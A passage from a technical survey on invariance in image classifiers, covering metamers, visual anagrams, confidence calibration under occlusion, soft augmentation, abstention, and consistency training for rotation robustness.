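| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, SnS | 93.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

The results for the standard network seem to conflict because the two methods have opposite goals. A metamer that matches the pixels is almost the original photograph, so any observer recognises it. SnS at the pixel level searches for the picture most distant from the original that still excites the unit.

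In the late layer, the standard network's metamers lay at a distance of 357 from their originals, hardly closer than two photographs of the same class (385). In the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. Some of the standard network's poor results in this layer may therefore come from metamers that didn't match their originals well, although Feather and colleagues found that match quality didn't predict recognition in their own experiments.

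### Rearranging the parts

A classifier also shouldn't ignore how an object's parts fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator produced 72 such pairs, covering nine kinds of animal.

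A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. As with the 6 and the 9, a classifier that is invariant to rearranging the pieces must give both pictures the same label, so it would score zero. Guessing at random on each picture separately would score $1/81$, or about 1%.

| Network | Both animals correct | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 77.8% | 75.0% |
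| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| ViT-B/16 trained on labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% | 61.3% |

The best of the 86 networks came close to people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels are about equally accurate on ImageNet but differ by 54 points here, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to sensitivity to arrangement. BagNets can respond only to small regions, here at most 33 pixels wide. Their low scores suggest that the seams between neighbouring pieces don't reveal the answer.

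The models' feature vectors differed in the same way. In the last layers of EVA-CLIP, which scored 77.8%, pictures of two different animals did not have more similar vectors when they shared pieces. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.7%, shared pieces still made the vectors more similar at the end of the network.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2. The score collapsed when each patch in a middle layer could attend only to patches one or two steps away, but changed little when only those nearby patches were blocked. The model's sensitivity to arrangement evidently depends on comparing distant parts of the picture.

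A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If a network named each picture correctly 41% of the time, and its mistakes on the two pictures in a pair were unrelated, it would get about 17% of the pairs right, close to ResNet-50's score. Such a network might be fully sensitive to arrangement but bad at recognising painted animals. Counting how often a network gives both pictures in a pair the same label would better distinguish insensitivity to arrangement from poor recognition.

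Adversarial training made metamers much more recognisable but hardly changed the anagram scores. A network can therefore stop classifying noise as a cat and still be largely insensitive to where a cat's parts are.

### Are the pictures too strange to matter?

Late-layer metamers will never appear in real photographs, so a classifier may do its job perfectly well without handling them as people do. This objection is sound for everyday error rates, because none of these tests estimates how often excessive invariance causes mistakes on ordinary photographs. It is weaker as a defence of the claim that networks recognise objects the way people do.

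Feather and colleagues tested whether the metamers were hard to recognise because they looked noisy, by making the search favour smooth pictures. People recognised the smoother metamers of a standard AlexNet more often, but still less often than those of an adversarially trained version, and far less often than natural photographs. SnS uses a generator trained on natural images, which largely removes the noise, yet many of the standard network's pictures remained hard to recognise. However, SnS can find only images that its generator can produce. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their image generator may similarly cover only some of the ways parts can form an object.

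The objection applies less to the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. For each successful alteration, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label, so the digits were readable, even if they looked a little untidy. The example of the 6 and the 9 doesn't require artificial images.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer method that directly measures which changes to a photograph people can't see. A program changes the photograph step by step and adjusts the size of the change according to whether a participant can still tell the two versions apart. The participant sees both versions and then one of them again, for 200 milliseconds each, and says which one it was. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 supplies only the directions in which to search. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to changes based on its late ones, which Kamao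 and colleagues take as a sign that networks and people differ more in early visual processing.

Their pictures stay close to real photographs, which addresses part of the objection. But they measured whether people notice a difference, and people notice many differences, such as a slight tilt, that wouldn't change the label they give. Finding the label-preserving range in the same way would require participants to name the object at each step.

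## How confident should a classifier be when an image gets harder to read?

If something covers the lower bar of an E, the visible strokes are those of an F. A classifier can keep its answer or change it, but neither tells the user that the picture no longer settles the question. Lowering its confidence does. Confidence here means the probability that the classifier gives its own answer, which most networks compute from the class scores $s_k$ with the softmax formula:

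$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

### A covered E

Suppose that E is six times as common as F, and that the cover falls on both letters equally often, with probability $c$. Then

$$P(\text{E}\mid\text{visible}) = \frac{\frac67\,c}{\frac67\,c+\frac17\,c} = \frac67 \approx 86\%.$$

A classifier that is 99% confident in the uncovered E and stays 99% confident when the letter is partly covered is perfectly stable, but it will be wrong about one covered letter in seven, rather than the one in a hundred its confidence implies. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, penalizes this overconfidence. Its average over covered letters is 0.41 at a confidence of 86%, 0.67 at 99% and 0.69 at 50%, so 99% confidence is hardly better than a 50/50 guess.

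The right confidence depends on how often the cover falls on each letter, as well as on the pixels. If it fell on Fs six times as often as on Es, the right confidence for the same picture would be 50%.

### Three targets

The training target for a transformed image could be its original label with full confidence, the distribution of labels that people give it, or the probability of each class given what is visible.

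Ordinary data augmentation keeps the original label, but this doesn't have to make a network overconfident. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) explains that training on definite labels approximates matching the true class probabilities. If a network sees six covered Es for every covered F and can't tell them apart, its loss is lowest when it gives E a probability of 6/7, even though each label assigns all the probability to one letter. But no two photographs are identical, so a large network can memorise the label of each one, and then no conflicting label lowers its confidence.

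People's labels have a different weakness, because the share of votes for a letter matches its probability only if people choose it about as often as it is correct. If fifty people see the covered letter and all choose E because it is likelier, E gets 100% of the votes, even if each person is only 86% sure. If they don't know that E is more common, their votes may split evenly.

People can also err when a picture contains enough evidence to identify the object, as a fine-tuned network's success on Li and colleagues' covered pictures showed. Training the network on labels from the viewers in that test would have made it far less confident than the evidence justified. The viewers saw each picture only briefly, and the distribution of labels people give depends on how long they look.

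In principle, the best target is the probability of each class given the visible pixels. Nobody can compute this for real photographs, because it would require knowing how often each class produces exactly those pixels. This target also assumes that the classifier interprets the pixels perfectly. A network that often misclassifies objects in unusual poses should report its own chance of being right, even when a careful person would have no doubt about what the image shows.

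### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the pictures where it reports 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. A classifier that reported 99% for every covered letter would have an ECE of 0.13 on them.

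Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides all scores by a number $T$ chosen on separate labelled pictures, which never changes which class scores highest. In the two-letter example, $T = 2.56$ lowers 99% to 86%. That is right for a covered E, but the same $T$ also lowers 99% to 86% for an E in full view. A single temperature therefore can't correct a classifier that is overconfident only on transformed pictures.

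The result of recalibration also depends on which labels it is fitted to. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with one ambiguous group, whose members belonged to one class 70% of the time and to another 30%. Fitting temperature scaling to the majority labels lowered the ECE measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE measured against labels drawn in the true proportions from 6.26% to 9.64%. On small photographs with many human labels each, a ResNet-50 needed a temperature of 2.03 to match the majority labels and 3.18 to match the full distribution of labels.

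Tao and colleagues found that the repair worked as well with one randomly chosen person's label for each picture as with the full distribution. This is because, as with the covered letters, definite labels average out to the right probability if they occur in the right proportions, but a majority vote doesn't preserve those proportions.

An invariant classifier can be calibrated even where it can't be accurate. For example, it can report 50% confidence for both a 6 and its upside-down copy. In practice, networks don't reliably do this. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments showing that building in a symmetry the labels don't share can increase calibration error.

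### Lowering the target as more is hidden

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, reduce the target's confidence according to how much of a training picture is missing. They shift the picture so that part of it leaves the frame, and train the network to give the original class the probability

$$p = 1-(1-p_{\min})(1-v)^k.$$

Here $v$ is the visible share of the picture, $p_{\min}$ is the probability that a random guess is correct, and $k$ controls the shape of the curve. The other classes share the remaining probability equally. With 100 classes and $k=2$, the target $p$ is 95% when 77% of the picture is visible, 75% when half is visible, 37% when a fifth is visible, and 1% when none is. In the version that worked best, $p$ also serves as a weight, so a picture with little left visible has less influence on training.

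The curve's shape is based on Tang and colleagues' experiment with fragments of objects, in which human accuracy stayed high while a moderate amount was hidden and then fell steeply. The formula matches their results only roughly. With five categories and $k=2$, it gives a confidence of 66% at 35% visibility and 35% at 10% visibility, while Tang's volunteers were right 80% and 59% of the time. The numbers needn't agree exactly, because the experiment measured the visible share of the object and the formula uses the visible share of the picture, but the target confidences seem lower than human accuracy.

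Liu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in 100 classes. A ResNet-18 trained with the usual shifts of up to 4 pixels had an error rate of 20.8%. Shifts of up to 16 pixels with unchanged labels raised the error rate by 2.2 points. Training with softened labels and weights, and with shifts large enough to sometimes remove nearly the whole picture, lowered it to 18.3%. Label smoothing, which moves the same share of probability away from the true class for every picture, gave an error rate of 19.5%.

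The gains were larger on partly covered photographs. When square patches hid 80% of each ImageNet photograph, a standard ResNet-50 classified 3.4% correctly. Soft Augmentation combined with RandAugment, which applies random mixtures of other transformations, raised this to 19.0%.

Calibration also improved. On CIFAR-100, training a larger network with both Soft Augmentation and TrivialAugment, another set of random transformations, lowered the ECE from 4.9% to 1.8% and the error rate from 18.6% to 14.2%. Because both methods were added at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softer labels. It also doesn't measure calibration under occlusion, because the test images weren't occluded.

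### How much is hidden, and what

The formula sets the target confidence by how much of the image is hidden, regardless of which part. Covering 15% of an E can hide its whole lower bar, making it look like an F, but with two classes the target confidence is still 98.9%. Liu and colleagues point out that a few stripes may identify a tiger, while a mostly hidden cloak could be almost any garment. They suggest making the curve depend on the class or the individual image.

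Sharing the lost probability equally is another simplification, because an object that looks like a mostly hidden truck is more likely to be a car than a frog. *SAFLEX* (2024) criticises Soft Augmentation on this point and instead learns the soft labels and the weights during training, which also removes the need to design a curve for every transformation.

Designing those curves is difficult, especially for rotation. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) derived them from studies of human vision, the accuracy of another network and measures of image similarity. These sources gave very different curves for rotation. Many human studies report response times instead of accuracy, and the two can disagree. In Jolicoeur's experiment, for example, only the response times would give a reason to soften the label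 of an upside-down object. Using the accuracy of a network unfamiliar with tilted pictures would lead to a large reduction in confidence, but that reduction would reflect the network's weakness rather than a loss of evidence. Siedel and colleagues had no human accuracy data for shearing, the transformation on their list most similar to stretching, so they used the curve for rotation.

They found that softer labels clearly improved accuracy with random erasing, which blanks out part of a picture, and that the advantage grew as the erased areas became larger and more frequent. The benefit disappeared when they softened labels across all the transformations in TrivialAugment. Using Liu's curve for all of them lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 80.2% to 79.7%, and accuracy on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures from 62.6% to 60.0%. Erasing removes evidence, while many of the other transformations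 leave the object readable, which may be why a curve designed for missing pixels lowered accuracy.

### Training on people's disagreements

Human label distributions can capture what a formula misses, such as which class a picture resembles. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected these distributions for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. With no time limit, 2,571 people made 511,400 judgments, about 51 per picture. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records, for example, that some people saw a cat and others saw a dog in the same picture.

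Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional network designs on these distributions and, for comparison, on the single official labels. They then tested both versions of each design on other pictures.

| Average of eight designs | Official labels | Human distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, other CIFAR-10 pictures | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy, less similar pictures | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Loss, other CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.7 | 0.5 |
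| Loss, less similar pictures | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The less similar pictures came from related ImageNet classes, such as a zebra that counted as a horse. The loss fell much more than the error rate because it also penalises misplaced confidence. Networks trained on human distributions were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right, which is what one would want.

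Most of this information comes from a minority of the pictures. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), more than 80% of the images in CIFAR-10H have a label uncertainty below 0.1. The uncertain images are hard to label mainly because they are only 32 pixels wide, and none were deliberately rotated or covered. The label distribution of an original image can't be reused for a rotated copy, since people might be sure of an upright 6 but divided about the same digit on its side. Applying this approach to transformations would mean collecting new labels at each angle and level of occlusion.

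### Abstention

A system can use confidence to decide when to withhold an answer and pass the picture to a person. It usually accepts a prediction if the confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of pictures the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those pictures. With a good confidence measure, selective risk falls quickly as coverage decreases.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence helps decide which predictions to reject. A classifier that is right on 93% of pictures and always reports 93% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every prediction the same score. Conversely, halving all of a classifier's confidence values ruins its calibration but keeps the pictures in the same order, so abstention works just as well.

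Gogulapati (2026) tested *ShiftGuard* on a ResNet-18 that misclassified 7.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images. ShiftGuard used 1,000 separate labelled images to find a threshold for accepting answers at which the true error rate would, with high statistical confidence, be at most 5%. It accepted the classifier's answers on 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong.

Gogulapati also tried rejecting pictures whose feature vectors lay far from the average vector of the predicted class. He compared the signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mistake looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary confidence scored 0.92 and feature distance 0.82. Adding distance to two confidence measures lowered their combined score from 0.92 to 0.88. This fits the margin condition, which depends on direction as well as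 distance. The experiment used one network and a very simple distance measure, so a better distance measure might still help.

The 5% guarantee applies only if future pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures. Tilting the camera or putting a branch in front of the lens breaks that assumption.

### Confidence on rotated and covered pictures

A network can be confidently wrong about a rotated image, and its wrong answer can change with the angle. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) rotated a handwritten 1 through 180° and recorded the probabilities from LeNet, a small convolutional network. The network confidently classified the digit as a 7 between 70° and 100° and as a 5 between 110° and 130°, so a confidence threshold would have accepted both mistakes.

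Confidence can be misleading about which way up an image belongs. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) tried several orientations of each digit and kept the one that gave the most confident answer. This greatly improved accuracy on strongly rotated digits but lowered it on upright ones, because a wrong orientation sometimes gave the highest confidence.

For vision-language models, the result depends on how confidence is measured. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two small models about 100 food photographs, each with four possible names. Ferdous compared the confidence a model wrote in its answer with the average probability it had assigned to the words of that answer.

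| Qwen2-VL-2B | Accuracy | AUROC, written confidence | AUROC, word probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Rotated by 20° | 99% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Very dark | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model's written confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition, so it carried almost no information. The score of 0.98 under rotation is weak evidence because, at 99% accuracy, it rests on about one mistake. The rotation test mainly shows that a 20° tilt had little effect on this model's accuracy. Darkness, which removes information much as an occluder does, provides a more informative test. Accuracy fell roughly to the level of guessing, while the average word probability fell by less than 6 points, and neither signal separated right answers from wrong ones well.

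Occlusion also seems to cause overconfidence, although the recent measurements come from tasks other than naming objects. In *CAPTURe* (2025), a vision-language model had to count objects when some were hidden. Its confidence tended to be lower when its error was larger, but it was still overconfident on some of these pictures. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) examines programs that label every pixel of a satellite image. Several of the strongest were consistently overconfident in cloudy areas. The program it proposes also receives a radar image and uses disagreement between the two images to suppress features that clouds have corrupted. Its confidence in cloudy areas stayed close to its accuracy. Ordinary photographs come with no radar image, so the improvement may not carry over to them.

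Abstention also becomes less effective as images depart from the training data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared classifiers with an ideal one of the same accuracy that rejects all its mistakes before any correct answer. The gap between the real and ideal classifiers widened as the test data moved further from the training data, both for corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and for a toy dataset of rotated and sheared points. Temperature scaling improved the ECE without closing the gap, while combining several networks improved the order in which the system rejected predictions. Because the rotated and sheared data were points on a plane, the size of the effect on rotated or sheared photographs remains open. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls such input changes an underexplored problem for abstention.

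### Does lower confidence just hide poor recognition?

Soft Augmentation and human label distributions both made networks better at recognition as well as less confident, since they raised accuracy without abstention, which counts every mistake regardless of confidence. This partly answers the objection that a classifier trained to be unsure of occluded images only learns to lower its confidence on them.

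A harder test lets two classifiers abstain equally often and compares the accuracy of their remaining answers. Suppose a network correctly names 96 of 100 clear photographs and 60 of 100 heavily covered ones, or 78% overall. If its confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, accepting only the more confident half of its answers leaves its accuracy at 78%. If it is less confident about every covered picture than about any clear one, that half contains only the clear pictures, and its accuracy is 96%. The network recognises no more objects in the second case, but its confidence separates the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. Lowering every confidence value by the same factor would not change which half is accepted, so it would not improve the result.

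Xia and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for label smoothing. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet and varied only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks classified nearly every image, but as they abstained more often, the smoothed networks soon did worse than the ordinary ones. When the permitted error rate was 1%, the smoothed networks could classify almost no images. The objection is largely right for this method, because the lower confidence made it harder to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

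The cause is how smoothing changes the scores. Training pushes the score of class $k$ down in proportion to $p_k - t_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $t_k$ is the target probability. Smoothing by an amount $\alpha$ over $K$ classes lowers the true class's target by $\alpha(1-1/K)$ and raises every other target by $\alpha/K$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the top score gets an extra downward push of 0.0999 if the answer is right and an extra upward push of 0.0001 if it is wrong, so smoothing reduces confidence in correct answers but not in mistakes. Xia and colleagues recovered most of the loss by normalising the scores after training, which reduces confidence more when the top score is high.

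Soft Augmentation differs because it leaves the target confidence for fully visible pictures unchanged. That should help a system reject heavily occluded pictures first. But among pictures with the same amount hidden, the method is ordinary label smoothing and could damage the ranking in the same way. A lower ECE doesn't show which effect is larger. Testing this would require comparing accuracy at equal coverage separately for each level of occlusion, so that a classifier can't score better just by detecting occlusion.

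Even an ideal classifier would gain nothing in that comparison for the covered E and F, because all the covered letters look alike and rejecting half of them leaves the accuracy at 86%. If a system may be wrong at most 5% of the time on covered letters, it has to reject them all, but a classifier that reports 99% confidence would accept every one.

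## Can training make predictions stable?

If a tilted photograph still contains all the evidence for its label, the classifier should give the right answer as confidently as before. Data augmentation is the most common way to achieve this and often works, but it minimises average error, which can be low even when the classifier fails at particular angles or on particular classes.

### Averaging over part of the orbit

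At each training step, the program picks a few pictures, applies a random transformation to each, and adjusts the network's settings slightly to reduce the loss on the results. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that these random steps amount to minimising the average loss

$$\bar L(\theta; x, y) = \int_G L(\theta; gx, y)\, dQ(g),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's settings, $y$ is the label of picture $x$, and $Q$ is the distribution from which the program draws the transformation $g$. If it draws angles evenly between −30° and 30°, this is the average loss over the part of the picture's orbit within 30° of the original.

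Averaging makes the trained network depend less on chance details of the training set, such as the angle at which someone held the camera. Chen and colleagues prove that it reduces this random variation if transformed pictures are exactly as common in the data as the originals. Real photographs are mostly upright, so this condition holds only approximately, and augmentation also introduces a systematic error. Augmentation helps overall only if that error is smaller than the reduction in random variation. In Chen and colleagues' small test on CIFAR-10, cropping and mirroring helped more when the network had only half the training pictures, as expected if the main benefit is less random variation.

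A low average error guarantees very little about the worst case. The grid search of Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations of angle and shift. If every picture failed at exactly one of them, the average error would be 1/775, or 0.13%, and the worst-case accuracy would be zero. More generally, a picture that fails anywhere on the grid fails on at least 1/775 of it, so

$$\text{worst-case error} \le 775 \times \text{average error}.$$

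A low average error would guarantee 90% worst-case accuracy only if it were below 0.013%. Augmentation can still raise worst-case accuracy greatly, as it did on handwritten digits, but the training objective doesn't require it to. Worst-of-10 training targets the worst case more directly.

### Penalising disagreement

Augmentation compares each transformed picture with its label and never compares the network's two predictions with each other. A consistency penalty does. It adds a term to the loss for the difference between the predictions on $x$ and on a transformed copy $t(x)$:

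$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(t(x))\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of class scores, $\ell$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, use two versions of $D$. One is the squared distance between the scores, $\|f(x)-f(t(x))\|^2$. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the class probabilities $p$ and $p'$ that the network gives to the original and the copy:

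$$D_{\text{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p) = \sum_k p'_k \log\frac{p'_k}{p_k}.$$

Suppose a network that can answer only "cat" or "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 90% for an upright cat and 60% for a tilted copy. Both answers are right, but the KL penalty is 0.31. The penalty would be zero if the two predictions matched, even if both gave "cat" only 60% or both gave "dog" 90%. Because it measures only agreement, training still needs the ordinary loss to make the shared answer correct. The penalty doesn't depend on the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled pictures.

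The transformation $t$ can be random, or the program can search for the one that causes the most disagreement or the highest loss. Yang and colleagues tested both approaches on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Adding a penalty reduced the worst-case error by about 20% in relative terms (for example, from 40% to 32%) compared with earlier augmentation methods, without requiring more computation. Even with random transformations, the penalty roughly matched training on worst-case copies, with a fraction of the computation.

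They also prove that this kind of stability need not reduce accuracy on the original pictures, assuming unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent every invariant function, and label probabilities that are the same for every version of a picture. A further assumption, that the sets of transformed versions don't overlap, is harder to satisfy. If a dataset contains digits at every angle, and the network must give the same prediction for any two versions up to 30° apart, then six such steps connect a 6 to a 9. If the digits are mostly upright, the intermediate angles needed to connect them are missing. The street numbers in SVHN vary somewhat in tilt but are rarely upside down, and robust training on that dataset raised accuracy on the original pictures as well.

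### How much must the features hold still?

Both methods act on the network's output, so the features can still move. With a linear final layer, a move $\delta$ in feature space changes the score of class $k$ by $w_k\cdot\delta$, and the squared-distance penalty is

$$\|f(x)-f(t(x))\|^2 = \sum_k (w_k\cdot\delta)^2.$$

This penalty is zero whenever $\delta$ is perpendicular to every weight vector. With 10 classes and 512 features, at least 502 independent directions are perpendicular to all the weight vectors, so the features can encode the angle without any penalty. With 1,000 classes and 768 features, the weight vectors can span the whole feature space, and the penalty is then zero only if the feature vector doesn't move. Augmentation is less strict, since the scores can change as long as the right class keeps a high probability. A penalty on the features themselves, $\|\phi(x)-\phi(t(x))\|^2$,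 would be the strictest, because it also penalizes movement in directions that the final layer ignores.

Augmentation changes the network's inner layers. Bruintjes and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations and measured how its features responded when the image shifted. Random crops and RandAugment made the features more stable from the middle layers onwards, while mirroring had no significant effect and CutMix made the middle layers slightly less stable. Smaller networks also had more stable intermediate features, perhaps because they have less capacity for separate versions of the same feature. These tests used shifts, so they don't show how much more stable training on rotations would make the features.

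### Separate units for upright and rotated pictures

A network can learn to recognise rotated pictures without learning to ignore rotation in general. Suppose one unit responds only to upright cats, another responds only to upside-down cats, and the final layer adds both to the score for "cat". Turning a picture of an upright cat upside down moves the features from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, but the score stays at 1. The features still show which way up the cat is. This solution doesn't carry over to dogs, which would need their own upside-down unit and upside-down training pictures.

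Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, used that limitation to test which solution networks learn. They trained a version of AlexNet to identify 388 people from photographs of their faces. The training set included both unaltered and transformed photographs of some people, but only unaltered photographs of the rest. If the network had learned invariant features, it should recognise transformed photographs of everyone. The 12 transformations included turns of 90° and 180° and "thinning", a form of stretching that halves the picture's width.

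The network recognised transformed pictures of the people it had seen transformed, however few they were. Its accuracy on transformed pictures of the other people rose as more people appeared transformed in training. The improvement was much larger for blurring and similar filters than for geometric changes, and larger for thinning than for rotation, where it was only a few percent. Jang and colleagues suggest that geometric changes are harder because they rearrange distant parts of the face, and a turn of 90° or 180° moves the parts farther than thinning does. People also find stretched faces easier to recognise than upside-down ones.

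Measurements of single units support this account. If a unit's activity is $a$ for the original and $b$ for the transformed picture, its invariance is

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b},$$

which is 1 for equal responses and 0 if the unit responds to only one of the two. Activities of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.67. The researchers averaged this over only those pictures that activated the unit, since a silent unit would otherwise look perfectly invariant. Networks with more invariant units did better on people they had never seen transformed, but could do well on the other people without such units. After training on rotations, some units responded mainly to upright faces and some mainly to rotated ones, with many in between.

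The test is harsh because the training data discourage transfer. If only ten people ever appear upside down in training, an upside-down face always belongs to one of those ten, and the network can reduce its loss by ruling out everyone else. Jang and colleagues found evidence of this shortcut. The network mostly mistook transformed pictures of the other people for people it had seen transformed. The results for rotation and thinning come only from faces, because Jang and colleagues left geometric changes out of their ImageNet experiments, where objects already appear at various angles and sizes.

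### From common classes to rare ones

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, avoided that shortcut by rotating every class. They used handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, ranging from 4,828 training pictures in the largest class to 5 in the smallest, and rotated each training picture once by a random angle. To measure invariance, they computed the average KL divergence between the network's predictions for a test picture and for a rotated copy. The divergence would be zero if the classifier ignored rotation completely.

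Networks were much less invariant for the rare classes, even though they had been trained on thousands of rotated characters from the common ones. The pattern was the same when every class had equally many original characters and only the number of rotated versions differed, which suggests that the networks weren't simply failing to recognize the rare characters. Showing the rare classes more often during training helped somewhat, although this repeated the same five pictures and added no new angles.

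Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to train an image generator on the whole dataset, without class labels, to learn how pictures vary, and then use it to create new variants of pictures from the rare classes. On German traffic signs, this raised average per-class accuracy from 64.5% to 75.2% for a network already trained with the rare classes shown more often. It brought no improvement on pictures of 8,142 species, perhaps because the generator did not preserve the details that distinguish them. Zhou and colleagues did not try it on rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate pictures.

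A simple program can rotate pictures of every class by any angle, so in-plane rotation doesn't need a generator. Poor transfer matters more for changes that are hard to simulate, such as seeing a rare object from below or behind real branches. To handle those changes, a network may need varied examples of each class.

### Do larger datasets make augmentation unnecessary?

The transfer results suggest that larger datasets will help more with some objects than others. A web collection probably shows pens at every angle but few tilted lighthouses, and a network that has learned to classify pens the same way whatever their angle may not do so for lighthouses.

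Comparisons of existing models also suggest that more training data alone is not enough to make predictions stable. In Abbas and Deny's tests, SWAG did worse on rotated objects than Noisy Student, whose training set was far smaller but included rotated images. The two models also differed in design and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

Self-supervised training hasn't removed the sensitivity either. *What DINO saw* (2026) found it in DINOv2, and Mason and colleagues (2025) found it in DINOv3. A classifier built on such features still has to learn to ignore the angle. Neither experiment varied only the amount of data, so they don't show how much adding data would help.

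The question is hard to test for aspect ratio because standard training already includes stretching. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) describes random resized cropping as by far the most widely used augmentation. This method cuts a rectangle out of the picture, with a width between 3/4 and 4/3 of its height, and resizes it to a square. An object in the widest crops ends up a quarter narrower relative to its height. If a network trained this way tolerates mild stretching, that tolerance may depend little on the size of its dataset. The method does not rotate pictures, so it provides no similar training on tilted ones.

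### Some classes lose accuracy

Augmentation can raise average accuracy while making a network much worse at particular classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops that kept as little as 8% of a photograph. Cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. The losses can also carry over to new tasks. When the researchers reused the networks' features to classify species in another dataset, accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% if the original training had included cropping.

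One explanation is that the label-preserving range differs between classes. Balestriero and colleagues found that trained networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once half of it was gone. If the same range of crops is used for every class, the network trains on many pictures from some classes that no longer show what they are labelled as. This can't explain every difference between classes, because weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small without changing the pictures, also lowered accuracy on some classes.

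Balestriero and colleagues found that the classes harmed by cropping lost just as much accuracy when their own training images were left uncropped. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to misleading crops from other classes. For example, a small crop of a car may show only a wheel but is still labeled "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars even if the wheel pictures are left uncropped.

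Rotation could cause the same problem with 6s and 9s. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of each, and half the 6s are upside down while the other 6s and all the 9s are upright. If the shapes match exactly, a third of the training pictures that look like a 9 are labelled "6". If 6s were more than twice as common as 9s, the network would minimise its errors by classifying every such picture as a 6, including the real 9s.

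Kirichenko and colleagues therefore weakened the cropping for classes that the network increasingly predicted by mistake, such as "car" in the example. This raised accuracy on the affected group of classes by 2.5%. They also found that many of the reported losses came from ambiguous labels. With the original labels, accuracy fell by more than 4 percentage points in 83 of the 1,000 classes. Only 37 classes lost that much when the scoring accepted any label that human annotators considered correct for the picture. Under this scoring, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy for barn spiders. The original labels therefore exaggerated the losses, but some classes did become harder to recognise.

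### Rotation versus small pixel changes

Training for one kind of stability can weaken another. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained networks to handle random rotations, adversarial pixel changes, or both. The table shows their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They rotated images by random angles of up to 180° in either direction, and the adversarial changes could shift each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

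| Training | Original pictures | Rotated pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Both together | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Pixel attacks, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotations, then pixel attacks | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, gradually harder | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |

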